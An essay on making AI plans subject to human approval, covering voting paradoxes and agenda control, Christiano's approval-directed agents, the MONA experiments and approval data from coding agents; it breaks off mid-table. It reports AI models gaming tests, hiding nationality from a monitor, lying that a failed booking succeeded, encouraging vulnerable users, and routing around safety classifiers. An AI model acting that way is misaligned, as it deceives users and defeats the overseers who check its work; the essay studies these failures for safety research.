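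The paradox makes the definition of a single plan even more important for an approval condition. An agent that wants the whole programme can submit the parts separately and get all of them, without misleading anyone. It could also drop any one part and submit the other two as a package, which four of the five residents would prefer to its opposite.

The paradox can't occur if the majorities are large enough. For more than half of the voters to lose on more than half of the issues, more than a quarter of all individual votes must be on the losing side. An average majority of at least 75% therefore rules it out, but the average here is only 60%. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), it also can't occur if every pair of voters disagrees on fewer than about 41% of the issues. Humanity is unlikely to be that united, so requiring 75% approval for each part seems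 more practical. That would still let the lorry plan through.

### The power to make the proposals

In these examples, the agent decides what people vote on, which gives it a lot of power even if its proposals are honest. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies officials who propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If the voters reject it, they get a fallback, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The paper assumes that the officials know what the voters want and that they want to spend as much as possible.

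The same reasoning applies to a city with no car-free streets. The deciding voter, whose vote settles whether a plan gets a majority, would like 5 kilometres of them and judges any other length by how far it is from 5. The agent wants 10 kilometres, because that would prevent more deaths. It proposes 9.9. She votes yes because 9.9 is 4.9 kilometres from her preferred length and the current length, zero, is 5 kilometres from it, so the agent gets almost everything it wanted without lying or making threats.

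| Car-free streets now | What the agent can get |
|---|---|
| 0 km | Almost 10 km |
| 2 km | Almost 8 km |
| 4 km | Almost 6 km |
| 5 km | No increase |

The proposer can get more when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal therefore conclude that voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, though they admit this looks perverse. Here, if the city let the agent create 4 kilometres without a vote, the agent could get only about 6 in total instead of almost 10. A good null action therefore also protects the approvers from one-sided proposals.

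An agent whose plans people can veto is in the same position as these officials, so it will choose a plan that people only just prefer to it doing nothing.

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Real officials don't know exactly what voters will accept, so they may have to ask for less to be safe. An AI that predicts approval well would need a smaller safety margin. Letting others make proposals too would help more, since the deciding voter would choose 5 kilometres over 9.9 if somebody offered it.

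### A series of honest votes

An agent that makes the proposals may get even more of what it wants if it can hold several votes. Suppose a council of three can keep the roads as they are, build crossings, install cameras or charge a toll. The agent likes the toll best, followed by cameras, crossings and no change.

| Councillor | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change | Toll | Cameras | Crossings |
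| 2 | Cameras | Crossings | No change | Toll |
| 3 | Crossings | No change | Toll | Cameras |

The agent first proposes crossings, then cameras instead of crossings, then a toll instead of cameras. Each proposal wins by two votes to one, so the city ends up with a toll, even though all three councillors prefer no change to a toll.

Majority preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, even when each voter's preferences are consistent. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proves that when people vote on policies with several dimensions, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other, including one that everybody likes less than the first. The proof needs only weak assumptions, mainly that preferences are continuous and that no two people have exactly the same preferences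 in any small region.

Using this result to control a vote takes more. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what the proposer needs:

- The proposer knows everyone's preferences.
- Voters act on even the slightest preference.
- They choose between the two options in front of them without thinking ahead.
- The existing policy takes part in the first vote, not the last.
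- The proposer can make as many proposals as it likes, and they can differ as much as it likes.

Feld and colleagues also show that it is usually much easier to move policy towards the centre of opinion than away from it. Reaching an extreme policy may take an impractically long series of votes that swings wildly from side to side. People would probably notice this if they had to vote in person, but might not if the agent only predicted their votes. Human politicians lack the knowledge and patience to arrange such a series, but an AI may well have both.

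Thinking ahead doesn't necessarily protect voters either. In the council example, suppose everyone knows that the voting will last exactly three rounds and that the agent will choose each proposal after seeing the last result. If the crossings pass in the first round, the next two rounds lead to cameras and then the toll. If they fail, the next two rounds lead to crossings and then cameras. The first vote is therefore a choice between ending with the toll and ending with the cameras. Councillors 1 and 3 prefer the toll, so they vote for the crossings, and the council again ends up with the toll, which all three like less than no change.

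The example comes from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023). They prove that, with enough rounds, such a proposer always gets its favourite outcome if and only if every other policy has an alternative that both the proposer and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds in the standard model when policies have at least three dimensions, and it also holds under majority rule whenever the proposer can add payments to its plans. The result depends on a deadline, since research that Ali and colleagues cite finds that proposers have much less power when people can always reopen a decision.

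A simple safeguard is to end each series with a vote between the surviving plan and the original situation. The toll would lose that vote three to nothing, and the agent could get the crossings at most. But the agent mustn't carry out plans as they pass, because the city might then be unable to return to the original situation. The safeguard also can't stop the agent from proposing 9.9 kilometres of car-free streets in a single vote.

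### Letting a smaller body decide

Humanity can't study every plan, so a designer might give the decision to representatives. In a world assembly of 1,000 members, an agent would need the support of only 501 people. If the members represent districts of equal size and vote as their districts wish, a plan can pass with the support of just over half of the voters in just over half of the districts, or about a quarter of all voters. A small body also gives the agent more incentive to influence the few people who can veto its plans.

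Drawing the members by lot shortly before each vote would make them harder to influence in advance. A panel of 1,000 would also represent public opinion quite well. If 45% of people support a plan, the chance that a majority of the panel supports it is less than 0.1%. But somebody still has to run the lottery and decide whose names go into it.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, suggest that regulators or civil society groups could represent people who lack technical knowledge, and that different groups could have different weights at different stages of an AI's development. They also want a democratic process, such as a council with expert advisers, to set the weights. This seems better than letting the AI's developer set them, but somebody has to choose the council, so Baum's point about the first list of voters still applies.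 AI companies now make many of these choices. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls this "private, unaccountable sovereignty", and finds that people openly disagree about matters such as an AI's guardrails.

People who can't win the voters' approval may try to change who the voters are. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, imagines a country that builds a powerful AI to follow the values of everyone alive. A rival country then kills the first country's population, and the AI follows the rival's values. If AIs had votes, someone could also make millions of copies of an AI that agreed with them. Hibbard's fixed list of judges from an earlier date would prevent both, but the electorate could then never change.

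### People who cannot answer

About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. If a plan needs approval from more than half of everyone alive, and children count towards the total but can't vote, it needs approval from about two-thirds of everyone else. If children don't count at all, 2 billion people have no direct say. Baum thinks this may matter little as long as their parents count, because parents care a great deal about their children's future.

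People not yet born have weaker protection. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes that an AI that follows present people's preferences will protect future people if present people care about them, but that this concern probably fades for the distant future. Baum suggests that somebody alive could vote on their behalf, but the effect would depend on how many votes that guardian had. A single vote would make almost no difference, while one vote for each of 100 billion future people would outweigh all 8 billion people alive, and the agent could then win approval by influencing only the guardian. It may be better to give a few independent guardians a veto over irreversible plans.

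Most people have no opinion on most plans. For example, 3% of people might approve of a plan to change the standard for traffic-light timers, while 1% object and 96% have never thought about it.

| How the rule treats people with no opinion | Approval |
|---|---|
| As a yes | 99% |
| As a no | 3% |
| Leaves them out | 75% |

If people who express no view are left out of the count, an agent that decides who hears about a plan can skew the result by telling mainly those who are likely to approve. This rule otherwise looks the most reasonable, and most elections apply it to people who don't vote.

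*One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that votes on each law according to its owner's preferences, with the owner free to step in at any time. This is a form of predicted approval with one model per person. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out. If 48% of people would approve of a plan and each delegate has an independent 5% chance of voting wrongly, about 48.2% of delegates would vote yes, and the plan would still fail. But if 5% of the objectors' delegates wrongly vote yes and all other delegates vote correctly, approval rises to 50.6% and the plan passes. Delegates built on the same AI model could easily share such a bias.

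*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues against replacing votes with an AI's summary of what the public wants. Voters choose how to express their preferences, and everyone can understand how votes are counted, but few people could check how an AI turned their words into a number. AI delegates may be acceptable for blocking plans, but approving a dangerous plan should also require votes that people cast themselves.

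### How AI training already combines verdicts

Developers of language models already turn many people's judgements into one score. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a scoring model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that, with unlimited data and a scoring model that can give any answer any score, this method ranks answers as a voting rule called the Borda count would. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) makes the same connection. In a Borda count, each voter gives a plan one point for every other plan they rank below it. This tends to favour compromises that many people find acceptable, but it also makes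 the result depend on which plans are listed.

For example, three residents prefer safer junctions to cameras and two prefer cameras, so the junctions win by 3 points to 2. The agent then adds a second camera plan that is almost identical to the first, but that everyone likes slightly less. The junctions now get 6 points, the first camera plan 7 and the second 2. The first camera plan wins, although three of the five residents still prefer the junctions to either camera plan.

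Language models often produce near-copies because they can word the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. It provably limits the effect of near-copies, but designers have to specify when two answers count as close. This is hard for plans, since two almost identical road plans may differ in whether ambulances can get through.

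There is also a proof that a scoring model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when everyone agrees which is better. This can happen when the model calculates scores from a limited set of features, because a setting that fits most comparisons may get a few others wrong. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are, but an agent that searches for highly rated plans might find one that everybody considers worse than doing nothing.

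A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, does not give each answer a single score. In a simple case with a fixed list of options, it leads to a maximal lottery, which picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it on average in majority comparisons. In the council's case, the lottery picks crossings, cameras or no change with a one-third chance each, and never picks the toll. The agent can no longer get the toll by choosing the order of votes, although it may still influence the result by choosing which options go on the list.

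None of these methods can reliably protect a minority if the data don't show how much people care. If each person makes only one comparison, a population in which everyone is indifferent between two plans can give the same results as one split evenly between strong supporters of each. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these populations apart, under fairly mild assumptions about people's preferences.

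## Does it help to make approval the AI's aim instead of a condition?

Developers who train a language model to produce highly rated answers already make approval something like the model's aim. Christiano described the approval-directed agent in 2014 and argued that this kind of aim could be safer than giving a capable AI a goal of its own. In his essay, an AI called Arthur always takes the action it expects its human overseer, Hugh, would rate highest after long thought.

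### No other goal to protect

Plan D, winning the approver over before carrying out plan A, made sense for the agent because plan A was worth 100 points to it whatever the approver thought. Arthur gets no such points, so if Hugh would rate plan A poorly, it is a bad option for Arthur.

Arthur could still gain from flattery if it tried to raise its future ratings. Christiano's rule prevents it from trying, because Arthur chooses each action by that action's rating alone. For example, if Arthur has to send Hugh a briefing today and make a proposal tomorrow, it chooses the briefing without considering how the briefing will affect the proposal's rating.

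| Today's briefing | Rating of the briefing | Rating of tomorrow's proposal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Flattering and one-sided | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

An AI that maximised its total approval would send the flattering briefing. Arthur sends the honest one because Hugh rates it 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5. Arthur can still work towards distant results, but only if Hugh foresees them. For example, Hugh can give a new junction a high rating today if he expects it to save lives in ten years.

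On an Arbital page, Christiano uses "act-based" to describe approval-directed agents, AIs that imitate their users, and AIs that serve their users' short-term preferences. He thinks they can all tolerate some errors in how they model people. An AI needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that nobody would approve of being killed.

Hugh has to choose ratings that reflect what is at stake, though. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. If Hugh would instead rate an unnecessary stop 0.995, stopping has an expected rating slightly above 0.995, and Arthur stops.

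### Limited by the overseer

Arthur takes only actions that look good to both itself and Hugh, so the quality of its decisions depends on whichever of them is less capable. If Hugh is a poor chess player, Arthur plays the moves Hugh would consider good, even when it can see better ones. An AI trying to win would play the better moves.

Arthur can still be very useful, since it may be far cheaper and faster than Hugh. Christiano also wanted the two to improve together, starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer. Arthur could replace its overseer with a better one if Hugh approved. A commenter on the essay thought this was dangerous, because a manipulator would have to fool Hugh only once, when he handed over control, instead of about every action.

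Christiano expects milder failures in return for the lower ceiling. If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything superficially, Christiano thinks Arthur would behave half-heartedly and Hugh would soon notice. An AI with a slightly wrong goal may work hard at it and hide the mistake, because a correction would interfere with that goal. Arthur has no reason to hide anything unless Hugh would approve of hiding it. An exception could arise if the designers accidentally specified some other intelligent overseer instead of Hugh. That overseer might approve of deceiving Hugh to avoid being replaced, but Christiano considers this mistake unlikely.

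I find the prediction of a listless agent convincing if Hugh's mistakes are small and affect all the options about equally. It is less convincing if he greatly overrates a few strange actions, because Arthur picks the highest-rated action, and a wide search is good at finding such mistakes.

### Would the top-rated action brainwash the overseer?

Another commenter imagined Arthur with unlimited computing power and a perfect scan of Hugh's brain. For every possible course of action, a simulated Hugh reads a detailed description and turns a dial to show how much he approves. The commenter expected this search to find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into turning the dial all the way up. IssaRice collects similar doubts in *Possibility of act-based agents*, including that an approval-maximiser still picks whatever scores highest.

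Christiano replied that Arthur would find such a sequence only if it searched over whole sequences. With 100 options at each step, there are 100 billion billion sequences of ten steps, but an agent that chooses one step at a time has to rate only 1,000 options. A rare description that brainwashes people is much less likely to turn up among 1,000 candidates. But a single action can also be complicated. If Arthur can send Hugh a 500-word message in one step, there are more possible messages than sequences in this example.

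He also pointed out that the brainwashing happens when the simulated Hugh reads the description, so the actions need not do any harm. This is only slightly reassuring, because we then can't tell from the rating whether the actions are harmless or terrible.

Even if Arthur acts only on approval, it might pursue goals in its internal reasoning, for instance by running a calculation because it will help predict Hugh's ratings. Christiano's second reply suggested that Arthur should instead run each calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Hugh presumably wouldn't approve of a search for words that disable his judgement, so Arthur would never start one. The smallest operations, such as moving data from one part of memory to another, would simply follow the program, which avoids an endless regress.

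A critic objected that this only shifts Hugh's mistakes from actions to calculations, since he could misjudge either just as easily. One of the sceptics IssaRice quotes also asked what mathematics Arthur would use instead of picking the top score. Christiano himself has said the idea isn't really relevant to AI built with current methods. Developers train a neural network as a whole, so nobody decides which calculations it should perform.

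The third reply is to keep the overseer more capable than the process that proposes actions. Christiano's method is called iterated amplification. Hugh begins by overseeing an AI that is less capable than he is. Copies of that AI then help him check plans that he couldn't check alone. This team can oversee a slightly more capable AI, whose copies join the next team, and so on. The team never has to be much more capable than the AI it oversees, but it needs access to all the information the AI has, or the AI could rely on facts that the team has never seen. Christiano acknowledged that even an unintelligent process will propose something Hugh misjudges if it searches for long enough.

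He has withdrawn one section of the essay. It argued that developers probably couldn't get an approval-directed agent by treating possible agents as black boxes and selecting those that behave intelligently, because this gives too little control over what the intelligence is for. In a later note, he wrote that he no longer agreed, and that a powerful black-box search or gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network little by little during training, could probably produce such agents. His priority was now to make this work or find out exactly what stood in the way. The correction matters because developers train today's language models by gradient descent, so approval-direction would have had little to offer them if the original section had been right.

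### An approver who doesn't understand the plan

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) tries to preserve Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents without relying on iterated amplification, which it expects to be too weak to produce a superintelligence. A commenter doubted that amplification is too weak, pointing out that the language model GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved an open mathematical problem. The rest of the post doesn't depend on who is right.

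The post starts from a comparison by the researcher Abram Demski. An AI that maximises the output of its utility function could edit the function to return a huge number. Designers can prevent this by making the AI evaluate every plan with its current function, which gives the edit a low score. Like Alexandros's 2011 proposal, an approval-directed agent applies the same remedy to brainwashing by having the person as they are now judge every plan.

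Demski saw two difficulties. The first is that no person could evaluate every plan. A person going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, so an AI that did a useful amount of work might need billions or trillions of evaluations. Its plans would also use its own concepts, which people may be unable to understand. A learned model would therefore have to evaluate plans in the person's place, and its evaluations will sometimes differ from theirs.

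The second difficulty would remain even if the model were perfect. Suppose an AI is inventing new nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a made-up phrase. The approver has no idea what this means, and an accurate model would reproduce that ignorance. If the model rejects everything the approver wouldn't understand, the AI can't invent much. If it approves because the AI predicts wonderful results, the approval adds nothing to the AI's own prediction.

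A commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that a simulated person understands well enough to repeat the experiments. If the AI uses a concept the person lacks, it must have built that concept out of simpler ones, which it could explain in turn, unless the concept is nonsense and the person should reject it. This seems a good answer for anything a person could learn in a few weeks. If the explanation takes ten years of study, the approver may have changed a great deal by the end, and the AI will have had ten years to influence them.

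The post's own contribution is an analogy with human pride. Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think if he knew about it now, feels ashamed and usually drops the idea. The post attributes this to an innate "Approval Reward" in the human brain. If that is correct, an intelligent mind can judge its plans by someone else's imagined approval, even when it could easily get real approval by cheating.

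The analogy shows that such a mind is possible, but not how to build one. Alex may still deceive Hugh if he has a strong enough reason. In the comments, one reader pointed out that nothing corrects an imagined approver who drifts away from what is good. Another worried that many copies of an AI might come to seek each other's approval instead of ours. The post's author replied to the first reader that they have no plan for aligning a powerful AI and that the post doesn't offer one.

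### Training an AI one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested part of Christiano's idea. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. Its method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, targets hacks that take several steps, such as tampering with a test now to pass it later.

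In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours an action for the reward it earns now and for the later rewards it makes possible:

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term with a forecast by a person or another model of how useful the action will be:

reward now + approval now

In the example of the two briefings, ordinary training would favour flattery because of its effect on tomorrow's rating, while MONA would favour honesty. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, an agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval it gets for the current step. A large enough immediate reward can also outweigh a bad forecast, just as it can outweigh a finite penalty, so MONA isn't a veto.

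In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was cheating. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower on the tests the models wrote for themselves but higher on separate, high-quality tests that neither had seen.

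The second experiment used invented loan applications from English and Welsh people. The model first summarised an application and then decided whether to grant the loan, using only its summary. Farquhar and colleagues wanted it to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. But they built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

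The model with ordinary training got a nearly perfect score and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary praised a low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned of "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

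In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model with ordinary training still hid nationality. They think the model tended to avoid the subject before this training began. An approver who reads a model's summaries may therefore miss what drives its decisions, even if nobody is rewarding the model for hiding it.

### When the forecast includes the trick

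These results depend on how the approver forms the forecast. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the original model finish each task and used its score as the approval. The model in training soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy's decision, so nationality again influenced the outcome. They expect a prediction market to have a similar weakness. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would reward the summary without knowing why it would score well.

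A person's imagination can go wrong in the same way. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) talks with Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, about an objection by the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI is writing a book and the approver reads its first paragraph. They imagine the finished book selling well but don't realise that it will be propaganda for AI. Their approval then rewards the first step of a long plan to mislead people, even though the training optimises only one step ahead.

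Filan pointed out that the danger comes from foreseeing only some of an action's effects. Suppose the mayor in our earlier example is rating the software update that stops every car. If she can't foresee its effect on road deaths, she has no reason to rate it highly. If she foresees that deaths will fall and that no car will start, she rejects it. But if she foresees only the fall in deaths, she gives it an excellent rating.

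Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought people rarely predict a result well while missing how it comes about. The AI would also have to happen to try such an action during training before the action could be reinforced. Filan replied with the case of an AI that sets up a company and tells it to make money. The approver can be fairly sure that the company will make money but not know how. This situation seems common to me, since people often judge contractors and employees by their results. Lindner said designers have to avoid such approval signals but that he had no general method for doing so.

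MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long programs removed the advantage of doing this. In a blog post about the *MONA* paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single steps are easier to check and usually do less damage, so leaving only single-step tricks would be progress. In the interview with Filan, Lindner recommended making each step as long as possible without allowing the AI to do catastrophic harm within it. A designer might review an agent's work after an hour, for example, instead of after a day. Shorter steps wouldn't stop an AI from flattering a mayor, though, because that takes only one message.

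### How much ability does it cost?

In the programming and loan experiments, MONA lowered the score measured in training, but the designers preferred the resulting behaviour. A lower score is a real loss when the score is accurate and people can't see why a move is good. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an AI trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

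Filan wasn't so sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it. People can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had. Lindner said this happens to him with students' research proposals, and he expects an AI trained on his approval could become a much better researcher than he is. Farquhar and colleagues give this some mathematical support. They prove that if an action's approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after it, MONA does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward. MONA may do much better, but the proof doesn't show how much better. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur.

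In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for existing systems, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They meant it for later systems whose reward hacking people might not notice. Lindner said the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations but found it too hard to train language models on longer tasks when the project began. One of the researchers said in the comments on their blog post that the core team had moved on to other work.

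*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a small follow-up to their third experiment, in which an agent on a four-by-four grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. The original experiments used ideal approval, which the researchers calculated from a program that already did the task properly. Heath replaced this with two simple models trained on examples. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to cheating, and the approval was the difference between their predictions.

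| Training | Agent cheats | Agent does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, and the third is the best of Heath's runs with learned approval. That run is a small-scale version of Demski's first difficulty, with a learned stand-in instead of a perfect approver. The agent never cheated, but it seldom did the task. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might teach the agent to do the task properly or to block the camera.

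## How well does human approval work with today's AI systems?

No company has deployed an AI system with an explicit approval condition in its utility function. But people routinely approve or reject the actions of AI agents, developers train models on human judgments, and other models increasingly make these judgments in people's place. An approval condition would rely on the same human judgments or on similar substitutes, so how well these have worked is evidence of how well such a condition might work.

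### Approving one command at a time

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked most subscribers for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a figure of 93% and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

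Most of the commands are routine and safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic paid for a coding study with 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. An automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

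| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. These missed commands were apparently harder for people to catch too, so multiplying the two miss rates would slightly overstate the protection.

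People also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An agent seeking approval for a dangerous command could therefore raise its chances from about 83% to 95% just by asking later, without deceiving or frightening anyone.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial reason to prefer the classifier, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask can work for longer. The testers also had no project of their own at stake, and a developer who might lose a week's work might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. These factors could change the size of the gap but seem unlikely to reverse it.

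The company's data from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also relies on a language model's grading of the harm.

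Users pay more attention to plans than to single commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of those rejections probably just mean "do it another way", but they still show that people read the plans. This is a good reason to ask for approval of whole plans, as long as something else checks the commands, since someone who approves a plan to tidy up a project hasn't seen which files the agent will delete.

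Many users avoid the approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, often broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. If an approval rule interrupts people too often, they may get rid of it themselves.

### Letting a classifier approve

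Anthropic now lets the classifier make most of these decisions by default. The classifier is a language model that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, so its decisions are a form of predicted approval.

Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by asserting that the user has already agreed. The classifier did worse when the company tried leaving them in. Removing them also addresses the problem of an agent that writes 1,000 descriptions of its plan and sends the most persuasive one, because the classifier judges the plan without any description. This works for computer commands because the command itself shows most of what will happen. It wouldn't work for a mayor approving a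 road programme, who can't judge the programme by reading the contractor's work orders.

The classifier also has rules about what counts as one action. If the agent joins several commands together, the classifier evaluates the whole chain, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the program does. This prevents the agent from getting a dangerous operation approved by putting it inside something that looks harmless, as long as the classifier correctly identifies what the commands or program would do.

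Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of actions.

| Actions | Classifier's mistakes |
|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from staff's ordinary work | Blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones |
| 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped | Allowed 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Allowed 5.7% |

The second row matters most, although 17% of 52 is only about nine cases. In the mayor's trial, the useful measure was how much more often she approved sound plans than flawed ones. People clicking through requests do badly by that measure. They approve about 97% of ordinary commands and 86% of dangerous ones, so they are only 1.1 times as likely to approve an ordinary command as a dangerous one. The classifier's ratio is about 9 if it allows 99.6% of harmless actions and 11% of dangerous ones. These ratios are rough because the percentages come from different tests.

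When the classifier blocks an action, Claude has to look for a safer way to continue. It may instead find the nearest unblocked strategy, a similar action that is still dangerous but that the classifier allows. If each dangerous variant had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent with three attempts would get at least one through 43% of the time. Anthropic instructs Claude not to work around a block, and the system refers the decision to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

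There is some evidence that strengthening such a classifier against known attacks also helps it catch new ones. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an AI safety company, two weeks to attack one, and then strengthened it against the attacks that had worked. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, it still missed 7% of attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves, which makes sense only if they review them much more carefully than the testers did.

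### Training a model on human ratings

Human judgments also shape a model during training, long before anyone is asked to approve its actions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback favours answers that a scoring model predicts people will rate highly. Developers want correct answers, but a rater with only a few minutes approves answers that look correct, and the scoring model only predicts that approval. Training therefore rewards anything that raises the predicted rating, including a confident tone or an error too subtle for the rater to find.

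In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with real people. In one experiment, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. Training the model on predicted ratings raised the share of answers they accepted by 6 or 9 percentage points, depending on the scoring model, but hardly raised the share that was correct. With one scoring model, the evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

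In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings. They report major bugs in the code, which they think made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims, but in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* they call their counter-evidence "not comprehensive". The original numbers are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, though the reason to expect the effect still applies.

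Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a different kind of approval, the thumbs-up that users give a chatbot. They trained a small model that was already fairly safe, with other language models playing the users. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to tell them it had made the booking. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

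In another setting, users of a therapy chatbot wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, but it learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the users it encouraged. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests.

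These users were simulated, and the background information described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real people don't come with such labels, but a model that remembers months of conversation with someone may be able to infer that they are vulnerable.

### Do people really prefer flattery?

Agreeing with people when they are wrong, which AI researchers call sycophancy, is a mild way of winning their approval. If people generally prefer it, any system that learns from their approval will learn to flatter them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large datasets in which people chose between two answers. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user. Its judgements of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched those of humans about 92% of the time.

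| Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
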